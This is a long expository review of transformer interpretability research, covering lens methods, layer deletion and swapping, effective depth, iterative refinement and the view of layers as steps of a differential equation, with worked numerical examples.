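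The study ran a patching experiment, which doesn't depend on a lens. In one task the model had to answer A, B, C or D, and in another it had to call a text positive or negative. The researchers copied the state at the last position from the second task into the first, one layer at a time. Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter when the state was copied into an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the state was copied into a later one.

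A switch of this kind has to happen somewhere in any transformer, since replacing the last hidden state replaces the whole prediction, so only its location is informative. The study compared this location with the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked only valid options at the top. The two agreed well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-2 7B, so in those models the tuned lens correctly located the point at which the set of possible answers was fixed. In Llama-3 8B, the lens put the change too late, partly because it kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top choices. The study suggests that the remaining layers weigh the options against each other, but the experiment does not show this.

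### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a problem needs several steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, a transformer should need more layers for it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Their main method was to skip a layer by passing the state through unchanged, and then to measure how much the updates of later layers changed. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ its update after the skip, the effect is

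‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

An effect of 0 means the later layer did not depend on the skipped one. To catch layers that matter only occasionally, the researchers took the largest effect over all positions and prompts.

In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths problems, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those updates much less, but it changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping one in the first half. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier positions, skipping those in the second half had little effect on the tokens that followed, apart from a few layers at the very top.

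Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the current prediction. Their logit lens readings fit this. The KL divergence of the final distribution from the intermediate one began to fall around the middle, and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply. They didn't use a tuned lens, which might show agreement with the output earlier. But the mid-network change also appears in their experiments that skip layers, so it isn't just a product of the logit lens.

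The size of the updates is weaker evidence. Updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Only the sharpness of this drop needs further explanation, because even an untrained network should show some decline. The stream grows as layers add to it, while each layer's input is normalised.

To compare easy and hard problems, the researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later positions:

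d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

If the layers of a four-layer model have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, the score is 2. If a harder problem reversed the effects, the score would be 3. The researchers used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

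This is evidence against the simple idea that harder problems shift computation to later layers, but the score counts only effects on later positions, so it misses late-layer work that affects just the current token. Harder MATH problems may also need longer written solutions without making each token harder, since the model can read its earlier steps from the text.

Another experiment partly addresses this limitation. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one position with an average state, one layer at a time, to find out up to which layer the model still needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network. If it had worked through the steps in order, it would have needed the numbers for later steps until later layers, but it stopped needing them all at about the same depth. They showed this for individual prompts,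 and the result was less clear for a question that combined two facts.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception to this pattern and appeared to use all its layers. Its early layers made little use of each other's results from previous positions, and it began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. The other Qwen 3 models used more layers than Llama, but each still used about the same number for every problem.

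Transformers don't have to use a fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights across layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of data changed little. These comparisons relied on a few examples inspected by hand.

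Larger models may spread similar work over more layers. In one study, researchers trained linear maps to predict each layer's hidden states in Qwen 2.5 14B from those in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. If this holds beyond the one pair tested, it is more useful to report where a prediction forms as a fraction of the model's depth than as a layer number.

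The flat depth score is compatible with the finding that determiners appear around layer 5 and nouns around layer 20, because the two studies measured different things. A lens shows the first layer at which the final token is readable, while skipping layers shows which ones affect later computation. A comma may be readable at layer 5 even though the model runs every remaining layer and those layers change its probability. Easy tokens can therefore be readable early even if the model has no way to use fewer layers on them.

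*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the comparison to differently trained models. It covers Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in three versions: base, tuned to follow instructions, and trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Models of the same size share an architecture, so differences between them should come from training. The study again finds that models underuse their later layers, whatever their size, their training or the demands of the task. It uses the logit lens and the cosine similarity between updates and the residual stream, so it does not test whether the result holds with a different lens. The study calls for more robust and better validated measures of effective depth.

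## Do layers refine one guess, or do different jobs?

A model that uses about the same number of layers for every token could be repeatedly improving one guess or doing a series of different jobs. The idea of repeated improvement comes from work on residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed that successive blocks refine one representation instead of each computing a new one.

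In the same year, Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted layers from trained residual networks and found that the networks still worked, while image networks without residual connections stopped working. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* explains this by comparing a residual network to a collection of shallower networks, rather than by refinement.

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made the refinement idea testable by predicting that each layer should reliably move the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. In a residual image classifier, they found that updates consistently pointed against the gradient of the loss, especially in the final stage of the network. Belrose and colleagues noted that the argument applies to any network with residual connections, and repeated the gradient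 test and the deletion test on Pythia 6.9B.

### Why updates should point against the gradient

Let ℒ(h) be the loss we get by applying the model's final output step directly to a hidden state h. For a language model, this is the negative log-probability that the logit lens gives to the correct next token. If a layer's update is small, we can estimate its effect on the loss from the slope at the current state:

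ℒ(h(l+1)) ≈ ℒ(h(l)) + F_l(h(l)) · g(l)

Here g(l) is the gradient of ℒ at h(l). The dot product is negative if the update points partly against the gradient. The error in the estimate grows roughly with the square of the update's length. Applying the formula to every layer from l onward gives

ℒ(h(L)) ≈ ℒ(h(l)) + F_l · g(l) + … + F_{L−1} · g(L−1)

Training lowers the loss on the left, and one way to do this is to make the dot products on the right negative. But only their sum has to be negative, so one layer could raise the decoded loss if others lowered it by more. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that every layer improves the prediction.

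The formula can fail when updates are not small, as the three-word example shows. Suppose the correct word is "dog" and the state is (1, 0), where the loss is 1.41 using natural logarithms. The gradient is about (0.58, −0.85), and its dot product with the first layer's update, (0, 2), is −1.69. The formula therefore predicts a loss of −0.28 after the update, which is impossible because the loss cannot be negative. The actual loss is 0.32.

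The estimate is too optimistic here because, without normalisation, ℒ is always a convex function of the hidden state, so it curves upward and never falls below the straight-line estimate. Any update that lowers the decoded loss must therefore point against the gradient, but some updates that raise the loss do too. For example, adding (10, 7) to the state (1, 0) has a slightly negative dot product with the gradient, yet it raises the loss from 1.41 to 4.02 because it increases the logit for "cat" even more than the logit for "dog".

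The gradient test is therefore not independent of the logit lens. If the lens's loss falls from one layer to the next, the update between them must point against the gradient, at least when there is no normalisation. The test adds information mainly at layers where the lens's loss does not clearly fall.

### How much a small alignment can show

Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine similarities in Pythia 6.9B over about 16 million tokens. The similarities were negative at least 95% of the time but never above 0.05 in size. To see what chance would produce, they drew 250 random vectors with 8,388,608 coordinates and compared them in pairs. Only 5% of the random similarities were below −0.0006, while virtually all the measured ones were.

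The number of coordinates is the model's 4,096 per hidden state times 2,048 token positions. Each similarity therefore combines all the tokens in a passage, and the 95% refers to passages rather than single tokens. A layer could make the prediction worse for many tokens in a passage and still get a negative similarity.

A cosine of −0.05 is an angle of about 93 degrees, so the update is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. At most 0.25% of its squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest has no effect on the decoded loss, to a first approximation. That remainder could carry information that later tokens use or that later layers turn into a prediction. The improvement need not be small, because it also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. The result supports the claim that layers consistently improve the decodable prediction, but it doesn't show that this is most of what they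 do.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because real updates and gradients vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which makes larger similarities more likely by chance. This would not explain the consistent sign, but bias in the logit lens could. If the lens gives commas too little probability at some layer, an update that always raises their score will tend to point against the gradient, regardless of the passage. A stricter test would compare the updates from one passage with the gradients from another. Any remaining similarity would come from general corrections like this, not from a better guess about the passage.

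Updates could align perfectly with the negative gradient even if no layer read the guess it improved. For example, ten layers could each find some evidence for "Paris" and add it to the residual stream without using what the others had written. To distinguish this from refinement, researchers have to change what later layers receive.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues skipped each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Skipping the first layer did serious damage, but skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity.

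In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended this to more models and a second kind of intervention. They studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without retraining.

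They report that the altered models keep 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Accuracy here means how often the altered model ranks the same token first as the original model did, whether or not that token is correct. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, the top prediction would change at 50 positions at 95% accuracy and at 280 positions at 72%.

An average over ordinary text can also hide the loss of one ability. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a long word, so a layer that mattered only for copying names might seem nearly useless. Lad and colleagues partly address this with three benchmarks covering everyday situations, school science and predicting the last word of a passage. The benchmark scores followed a similar trend, but they are also averages over many kinds of question.

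Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If the layers are A and B, the normal and swapped results are

h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)) and h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

These are equal if neither layer depends on what the other writes, so we would expect swapping to have a small effect if neighbouring layers mostly worked independently. A small effect is also consistent with refinement, because the order of two layers would hardly matter if both took small steps against the same gradient. Lad and colleagues suggest that some operations can run in either order, but say this needs more experiments.

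The first layer was critical in every model. Deleting or swapping it spread the predictions over many tokens, rather than making the model repeat one token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the embedding by converting token vectors into the form the other layers use. The layer's attention block also uses the embeddings of earlier tokens, so their statement that the layer depends only on the current token is too strong. The statement does hold for the first MLP in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention and so doesn't receive that attention block's output.

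### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that models go through four stages, partly because deleting early, middle and late layers has different effects. An earlier version of their paper called this account a framework, but *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, calls it a hypothesis. It also renames the last stage from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration".

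In the first stage, *detokenization*, the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in early layers focus strongly on nearby tokens, and attention becomes less local in later layers. Lad and colleagues also compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier parts of the word to its last token. This is direct evidence that an early head helps join tokens into words, although the attention pattern alone doesn't show how much the model depends on that head.

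In the second stage, *feature engineering*, middle layers work out more abstract properties of the text. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy was highest in the middle layers of five models, but it stayed below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the probes recovered only a little of the relevant information.

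The other evidence for this stage comes from the logit lens, which showed little progress toward the next token in the first half of the models. Entropy remained high there, and both entropy and the KL divergence from the final prediction began a steady decline only around the middle. (One sentence in the paper says that the divergence is low in the early layers, which contradicts both its plots and its later description.)

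This apparent lack of progress is partly due to the logit lens, since the tuned lens's perplexity already falls in Pythia's early layers. Neither lens establishes how much of a prediction the first half of the layers contains. The layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues are better evidence for a change near the middle.

In the third stage, *prediction ensembling*, many components together turn the features into a prediction. Lad and colleagues read neurons' output vectors through the unembedding, as Geva and colleagues had done, to find neurons that strongly affect a small set of tokens. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, suppression neurons strongly lower them, and both have little effect on most other tokens. The effects of both types have high kurtosis, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

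Across the 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layers and became more common in later ones. Near the end, suppression neurons outnumbered them. This pattern also depends on the logit lens, because the classification applies the final unembedding to every neuron's output vector. A neuron in an early layer could promote a word in the encoding used at that depth, and the method would miss it. Applying each layer's tuned-lens translator to the output vectors and recounting would show whether these neurons are really absent from the first half of the network.

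In the last stage, the model adjusts its prediction by removing unneeded features and lowering the scores of unlikely tokens. Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers, where MLP outputs also grow and entropy falls. Geva and colleagues also found neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 that strongly lower the score of the leading word. Lowering that score makes the prediction less confident rather than sharper, which may be a reason to prefer the name "calibration". But falling entropy doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, which would require its confidence to match how often it is right.

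Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, so that layers 5, 6 and 7, for example, became 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating layers in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction. This effect is not specific to suppression. Any layer that adds to the leading token's score could produce it, because running the layer twice may add to the score twice. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark results. Greater confidence alone does not change which token ranks first, so the second pass probably improved the order of some candidates, which is some evidence of refinement late in the model.

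Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The boundary near the middle has the weakest support. Deleting or swapping layers on either side of it does little harm, so those experiments do not reveal it. Most of the evidence for it comes from the logit lens and from neurons classified with the same unembedding.

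### Why a missing layer does so little damage

The model's robustness to losing a layer fits the refinement view well. If a layer is deleted, the next one receives a slightly worse guess and can start correcting it. But the model would also still work if other layers supplied the same information, or if most of its computation ran through short paths that avoid the missing layer.

The idea of short paths comes from the residual connections. If the layers were linear, two of them would turn h into

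h + A(h) + B(h) + B(A(h))

With two layers, the state would follow four paths: through neither layer, only the first, only the second, or both. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths, so 32 layers give more than four billion. Deleting one layer removes half of them.

A model could lose half its paths and hardly change its output, because most paths can be negligible. Suppose each layer a signal passes through reduces its strength to 5% of what it was, and the strengths add up. Each path through k layers then contributes 0.05 to the power k, and the total over all paths through 32 layers is 1.05 to the power 32, or about 4.8. Paths through three layers or fewer make up 94% of this. Deleting one layer divides the total by 1.05, a loss of less than 5%. Real layers are not linear and their outputs can cancel, but the example shows how deleting a layer could have little effect even if no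 layer revises a guess.

Lad and colleagues think the robustness comes partly from this architecture, which lets training build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel. They consider this explanation compatible with self-repair, in which later layers make up for an error or a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and Rushing and Nanda in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Following Rushing and Nanda, *Is One Layer Enough?* links self-repair to layers that do similar or overlapping computations.

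If other layers compensate for a deleted one (self-repair), deletion measures only the part of its contribution that they can't replace. A layer could therefore produce most of an answer and still appear unimportant. Deleting the first layer may be so damaging partly because no earlier layer has prepared the state for the second one.

Some apparent self-repair comes from normalisation and doesn't require any layer to change its output. Suppose the three-word model starts at (1, 0) and two layers each add (0, 2), giving a final state of (1, 4). After division by the root mean square, "dog" leads "cat" by 1.03. If one update is removed and the other stays the same, the final state is (1, 2). With the original divisor, the lead would fall to 0.34. But the smaller state has a smaller divisor, so the lead is 0.63. Normalisation has recovered over 40% of the lead that would otherwise be lost.

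Neighbouring layers may also depend on each other more than their robustness to deletion suggests. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open-source models. They argue that additive contributions cannot fully explain how a model behaves. If one layer writes a vector and the next removes most of it, deleting the first layer may cause little damage because the second then has less to remove.

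Such a correction doesn't necessarily improve the prediction. It could be erasure of the kind Janiak and colleagues found. If one layer adds a vector and the next subtracts it, the effects of these two changes on the loss roughly cancel when the updates are small. Both layers can still lower the loss, but only through the other parts of their updates.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

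Deleting one layer and looking only at the output cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict a small effect. Other experiments would give different results:

| Experiment | Layers refine one guess | Several layers do the same job | Short paths work independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one middle layer | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Compare later updates with and without the layer | They change to replace what is missing | They change only if the duplicates normally hold back | They hardly change |
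| Delete more and more layers | The loss grows as fewer layers remain to correct it | The loss stays small until the last duplicate is gone | The loss grows steadily |
| Add a vector that favours a wrong answer | Later layers push against it | They have no particular response | The vector stays in the stream |

The last experiment would test refinement most directly. In a run on "The capital of France is", a researcher could add a vector for "Rome" to the state halfway through and measure whether later updates lower the score of "Rome" by more than usual. The researcher would have to hold the divisor fixed when calculating the scores, so that changes in it don't affect the result. Later layers might remove any unusual vector, so the test would need a comparison with an equally long vector unrelated to cities. It would also need a comparison with a sentence about Italy, where later layers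 should leave "Rome" in place, because a layer that removed it there too would not be responding to an error.

Swapping layers that are far apart would test whether layers do different jobs better than swapping neighbours, which probably do similar work even if the model has distinct stages. If all the middle layers made the same kind of correction, one could replace another several positions away. If the model has distinct stages, swapping two layers across a boundary should do more harm than swapping two layers equally far apart within one stage. Researchers should set the boundaries beforehand using other measurements, such as the distance over which attention heads attend, because they could otherwise place them wherever the damage was greatest.

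Existing results suggest that layers specialise to some extent. *Is One Layer Enough?* reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found that language models can lose some middle layers without failing, but that repeating a single layer severely degrades their performance. The middle layers therefore can't all perform the same refinement step.

### Refinement and stages in models for tables

*Is One Layer Enough?* reports several of these experiments on six transformers for tabular data. Such a model receives a table in which some rows are labeled, for example as patients with or without a disease, and predicts the labels of the other rows without changing its weights. It doesn't generate text token by token, so its layers don't have to prepare information for later tokens. The study used 49 datasets with two possible labels each.

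As in language models, skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late layer did little. TabICL and LimiX-2M were less sensitive to losing early layers. Both process the table before it reaches the main stack of layers. The larger LimiX-16M lacks this preprocessing and depended more on its first few layers. This supports the idea that the first layer of a transformer is often critical because it converts the input into a usable form, although the models also differ in other ways.

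Repeating certain layers slightly improved LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN, as we would expect if those layers took another step in a useful direction. But swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models. The study suggests that some layers may have adapted to each other in a particular order, or that a swap is harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once.

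The researchers also tested for self-repair by training a separate decoder for each layer, skipping one layer, and measuring how well every later state predicted the labels. Accuracy should drop and then recover if later layers repair the damage, but should not drop if other layers had already supplied the same information. When the researchers skipped a middle or later layer, accuracy often dropped and then recovered, most clearly in the second version of TabPFN, but the models could not make up for the loss of the first layer.

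Accuracy could recover this way even if no later layer responded to the damage. Suppose 12 layers each add independent evidence about the label, and skipping the third doesn't change what the others add. After the fourth layer, the state contains evidence from three layers instead of four, which could noticeably reduce accuracy. After the last layer, it contains evidence from 11 instead of 12, which may hardly affect accuracy. The decoders may also exaggerate the initial drop, because they were trained on states from the model with no layers skipped. Comparing the later layers' updates with and without the skip would show whether those layers repair the damage or just add their usual evidence.

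The study finds support for both refinement and specialised circuits in the same models. Representations of rows with different labels generally move further apart with depth. Probes trained on one layer also work better on later layers than on earlier ones, which suggests that layers add information while preserving what is already there. The study also identifies four stages similar to those of Lad and colleagues, but prediction ensembling was clearly visible in only two of the six models, and the last layer mattered less than in language models.

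Finally, the researchers tested whether a model needs different layers. They trained a small model with six layers, another with one layer, and a third that runs its single layer up to six times. The one-layer model without repetition was clearly worse than the other two. The repeated layer performed almost as well as six separate layers, with a fifth of the parameters. The researchers conclude that depth in tabular models mainly serves to repeat a computation, rather than to apply a series of fundamentally different transformations.

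The experiment shows that six sets of weights are unnecessary for this task at this scale. Six separate layers could still do different things, because training may find a different solution when the layers don't have to share weights. A reused layer could also do different jobs on different passes, because it receives a different state each time. For example, it could combine features on the first pass and compare rows on the third. Researchers could check this by recording which heads and neurons are active on each pass, and by testing whether disabling one of them harms performance equally on every pass.

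## In what sense can depth be treated as time?

Researchers often treat a transformer's layers as successive moments in time because the update h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l)) looks like one step of Euler's method for solving differential equations. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at each step, unlike in a model that runs one layer repeatedly.

### A layer as an Euler step

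A differential equation gives the rate at which a state x changes at each moment s:

dx/ds = φ(x, s)

Euler's method approximates the solution with short straight steps. With N steps between time 0 and time 1, each step is

x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/N) φ(x_n, n/N)

For example, if dx/ds = x and x starts at 1, the exact value at time 1 is about 2.72. One Euler step gives 2, four steps give 2.44, and 32 steps give 2.68.

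A residual layer has the same form as an Euler step of size 1/N for the equation dx/dt = φ if the layer's update, F_l, equals φ/N. The mathematician Weinan E proposed this view of deep networks in 2017. Chen and colleagues introduced neural ODEs in 2018. These models compute their output by solving a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Lu and colleagues applied the idea to transformers in 2019.

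Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, call the residual update mathematically equivalent to an Euler step. This is true of any stack of layers, so we can't predict anything about a network from the equivalence alone. We can always define the rate of change φ at time l/N as N times F_l, the update that layer l adds. This works even for a network without residual connections, because a layer that replaces h with G(h) adds G(h) − h.

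Damirchi and colleagues also tested whether quantities borrowed from mechanics could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They defined velocity as the length of a layer's update, acceleration as the change in velocity, and curvature from the angle between successive updates. Velocity worked best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. Even a consistent match would not have shown that the layers approximate a differential equation, because measuring the length of an update doesn't require assuming one.

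The analogy is useful if the hidden states stay close to the equation's exact solution, because mathematical results about solutions then apply to them. For instance, two solutions of a smooth equation that start at different points never meet. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) describes a 300-layer residual network trained to turn x into −x²/2. This function sends 1 to −0.5 and 2 to −2, so it reverses the order of positive numbers. The network's paths crossed, which the paths of a neural ODE cannot do.

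### When the approximation holds

Two conditions make the approximation good: each update must shrink as the network gets more layers, and neighbouring layers must do nearly the same thing. Sander and colleagues proved that in a network with updates scaled by 1/N, the gap between the hidden states and the exact solution is at most

(e^K − 1)/(2K) · C/N

Here K caps how strongly φ responds to a change in the state, and C is the greatest acceleration along the path. If C stays fixed, doubling the number of layers, N, halves the limit. But if neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount however many layers there are, each change must happen in less time, so C grows with N and the limit does not shrink.

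One of their counterexamples has a single weight per layer, which alternates between 1 and −1, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by N, the number of layers. Every layer therefore adds 1/N, and the network's total is 1. A differential equation that moves the weight linearly between 1 and −1 adds less whenever the weight is between those values, so its total is only 1/3. The error is 2/3 regardless of the number of layers. Interpolating the layers' outputs instead of their weights would give the right total here, so the network alone does not determine which equation it should approximate.

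Sander and colleagues proved that training can preserve smoothness in networks whose residual functions are linear. If the initial loss is small and the weights of neighbouring layers start out differing by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of layers, the weights stay that close throughout training. The network then approaches a neural ODE as N grows. The proof doesn't cover transformers, because their layers are non-linear and the non-linear case was left open.

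In their experiments on image classifiers, dividing the updates of a 101-layer network by N hardly changed its accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection (77.9% compared with 77.8%). To save memory in training, they also tried recovering earlier hidden states from later ones by taking Euler steps backward. This worked in very deep networks but failed when they trained the 101-layer network on ImageNet from scratch. Even success would not have confirmed the analogy, because they proved that backward recovery requires only small, well-behaved updates and works even if neighbouring layers differ sharply.

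### Do language models meet the conditions?

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found support for the first condition but not the second. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by similarly small angles. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

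Some of this shrinkage is automatic, because the stream grows as layers add to it. Doubling the number of layers would reduce the average angle by about 30% if the updates were random and equal in length, compared with 50% in the pattern Liu and colleagues found. The deeper Pythia models also tend to be wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the updates of neighbouring layers, which would point in nearly the same direction if the layers did nearly the same thing. They suggest that the middle layers work more like an ensemble, in which each layer attempts the same overall transformation with its own errors, which partly cancel when the model adds the updates together.

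To see what each possibility would look like, they trained small residual networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer one. When the 128-layer network used the same weights at every layer, its path was smooth, and the depth-related part of the small networks' loss eventually became inversely proportional to the cube of their depth, so doubling the depth divided it by eight. When the 128-layer network had independent random weights at each layer, doubling the small networks' depth only halved this part of the loss, and the updates from their neighbouring layers were nearly perpendicular. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models, the depth-related part of the loss was inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth divided it by about 2.3.

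The loss is weaker evidence than the directions of the updates, because smooth networks also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, especially if the target predictions were sharply peaked, as a language model's often are. The weak correlation between updates is harder to explain if the path is smooth, although larger updates specific to each layer could mask a slow common drift. Averaging the updates of neighbouring layers would help reveal such a drift.

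A more direct test would be to delete every second middle layer and double the updates of the layers that remain. If neighbouring layers were nearly identical and made small updates, the output would barely change. Swapping neighbouring layers, as Lad and colleagues did, is less informative because the output can also stay nearly the same when the swapped layers have different functions.

### Different weights, few layers and other tokens

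A differential equation can have a rule that changes over time, so separate weights for each layer do not rule out the analogy. They do make attractors harder to define. Suppose one layer moves the state of the three-word model halfway toward (0, 3), where the top word is "dog", and the next layer moves it halfway toward (3, 0), where the top word is "cat". Each point would be an attractor if its layer ran repeatedly. But each layer in a stack runs only once, and a third could move the state toward a different point.

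An attractor also describes where states go in the long run, but a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32, and to ask where the state would go next, we would have to invent a 33rd. Experiments that disturb hidden states can therefore show contraction, which means that different states move closer together over a certain range of layers, but not an attractor in the usual sense. In the example, (0, 0) and (4, 0) start 4 apart. The first layer moves them to (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), which are 2 apart, and the second moves them to (1.5, 0.75) and (2.5, 0.75), which are 1 apart. The states contract, although neither has settled anywhere.

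In a dynamical system, the complete state determines what happens next, so two paths that reach the same state at the same time must continue together. A transformer acts on a whole sequence of tokens, as *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) points out, and attention lets earlier tokens affect later ones, so one token's hidden state is not the complete state. For the 500th token in Llama 3.1 8B, the complete state after a layer has 500 × 4,096 numbers, or about two million. A plot of one token's path shows only a small part of this, so the path can cross itself even if the complete system never returns to an earlier state.

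In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) get around these problems by making assumptions. They reduce a document's hidden states at each layer to two numbers. The first measures how far the document's average state is from those of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second measures how many directions its tokens vary in. They then assume that the same rule governs these numbers at every layer, and that their values in the second half of the network indicate where the system would end up in the long run. In eight trained models, the fitted rule pulled states back toward a central point from every direction. In 156 runs of untrained networks, it pulled them back in one direction and pushed them away in another.

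Song and colleagues justify the single rule by noting that different layers usually sit at different positions, so most differences between layers appear as differences in position. But this also makes it hard to tell from their fit whether the rule depends on position or on the layer. They placed the central point at the median position of the trained models' later layers. Since those models end up near that point, we would expect their average movement to lead toward it, whether or not they would return after a disturbance.

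### Do tokens cluster with depth?

Treating depth as time can produce exact results about simplified transformers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, represent each token as a point x_i on a sphere, because a simple form of normalisation gives every vector the same length. In their main model, the points move according to

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j a_ij x_j), with a_ij = e^{β x_i·x_j} / Σ_k e^{β x_i·x_k}

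Each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens. The attention weights a_ij favour similar tokens, more strongly if β is larger. P_i removes the part of the average parallel to x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere.

Suppose two tokens start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 0 so that all weights are equal. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and removing the part parallel to the first token leaves (0, 0.5). An Euler step of size 0.5 moves the first token to (1, 0.25), which is scaled back to length 1. The second token moves the same way, and the angle between them falls from 90 to about 62 degrees.

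In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually meet at a single point from almost any starting arrangement, whatever the value of β. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general result to earlier work. They prove that convergence is exponentially fast if the tokens start at random positions and there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. In that case, the tokens almost certainly all start in one half of the sphere. The token furthest from the centre of that half moves toward an average of tokens that are at least as close to the centre, so it can't move further away. The region containing the tokens gradually shrinks to a point.

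The convergence can still be extremely slow when β is large. In simulations, the tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which took much longer to merge. In a transformer with only a few dozen layers, these temporary clusters could matter more than the final point, but Geshkovski and colleagues could not explain the clusters theoretically. The outcome also depends on how the transformer is idealised. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* describes a model in which tokens gather toward the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces, instead of at one point.

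The main model assumes a single attention head with the same weights at every layer, no MLPs and unlimited time. Every token attends to every other, and the queries, keys and values are the hidden states themselves, although some results allow other query and key matrices. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama satisfy none of these assumptions.

ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, comes closer. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia and compared the directions of the token states. More pairs pointed in nearly the same direction in later layers, and the effect grew when they ran the model for 48 layers instead of 24. However, they tested only one text, and ALBERT also has MLPs and several attention heads. Part of the effect could come from a vector that later layers add to every token. Adding (3, 3) to the perpendicular states (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives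 (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine similarity is 0.96, although the distance between them hasn't changed. Subtracting the average state at each layer before comparing directions would test this.

Geshkovski and colleagues connect clustering to next-token prediction by interpreting a few clusters as a few likely outcomes. But GPT-style models compute the next-token distribution from the hidden state at one position, and the theorem is about different positions becoming alike, not about one position converging on a prediction. If every position in such a model reached the same point, the model would predict the same next token after "The" as after "The capital of France is".

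### Models that reuse their layers

Some transformers do apply the same rule repeatedly. Dehghani and colleagues introduced Universal Transformers, which share weights across depth, and Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a larger language model of this kind called Huginn. It processes text through two ordinary layers, then a loop of four layers that normally runs many times, then two final layers. A fixed point of such a model is a state that a complete pass through the loop leaves unchanged. Researchers can run the loop as often as they like, so they can test whether the state reaches a fixed point.

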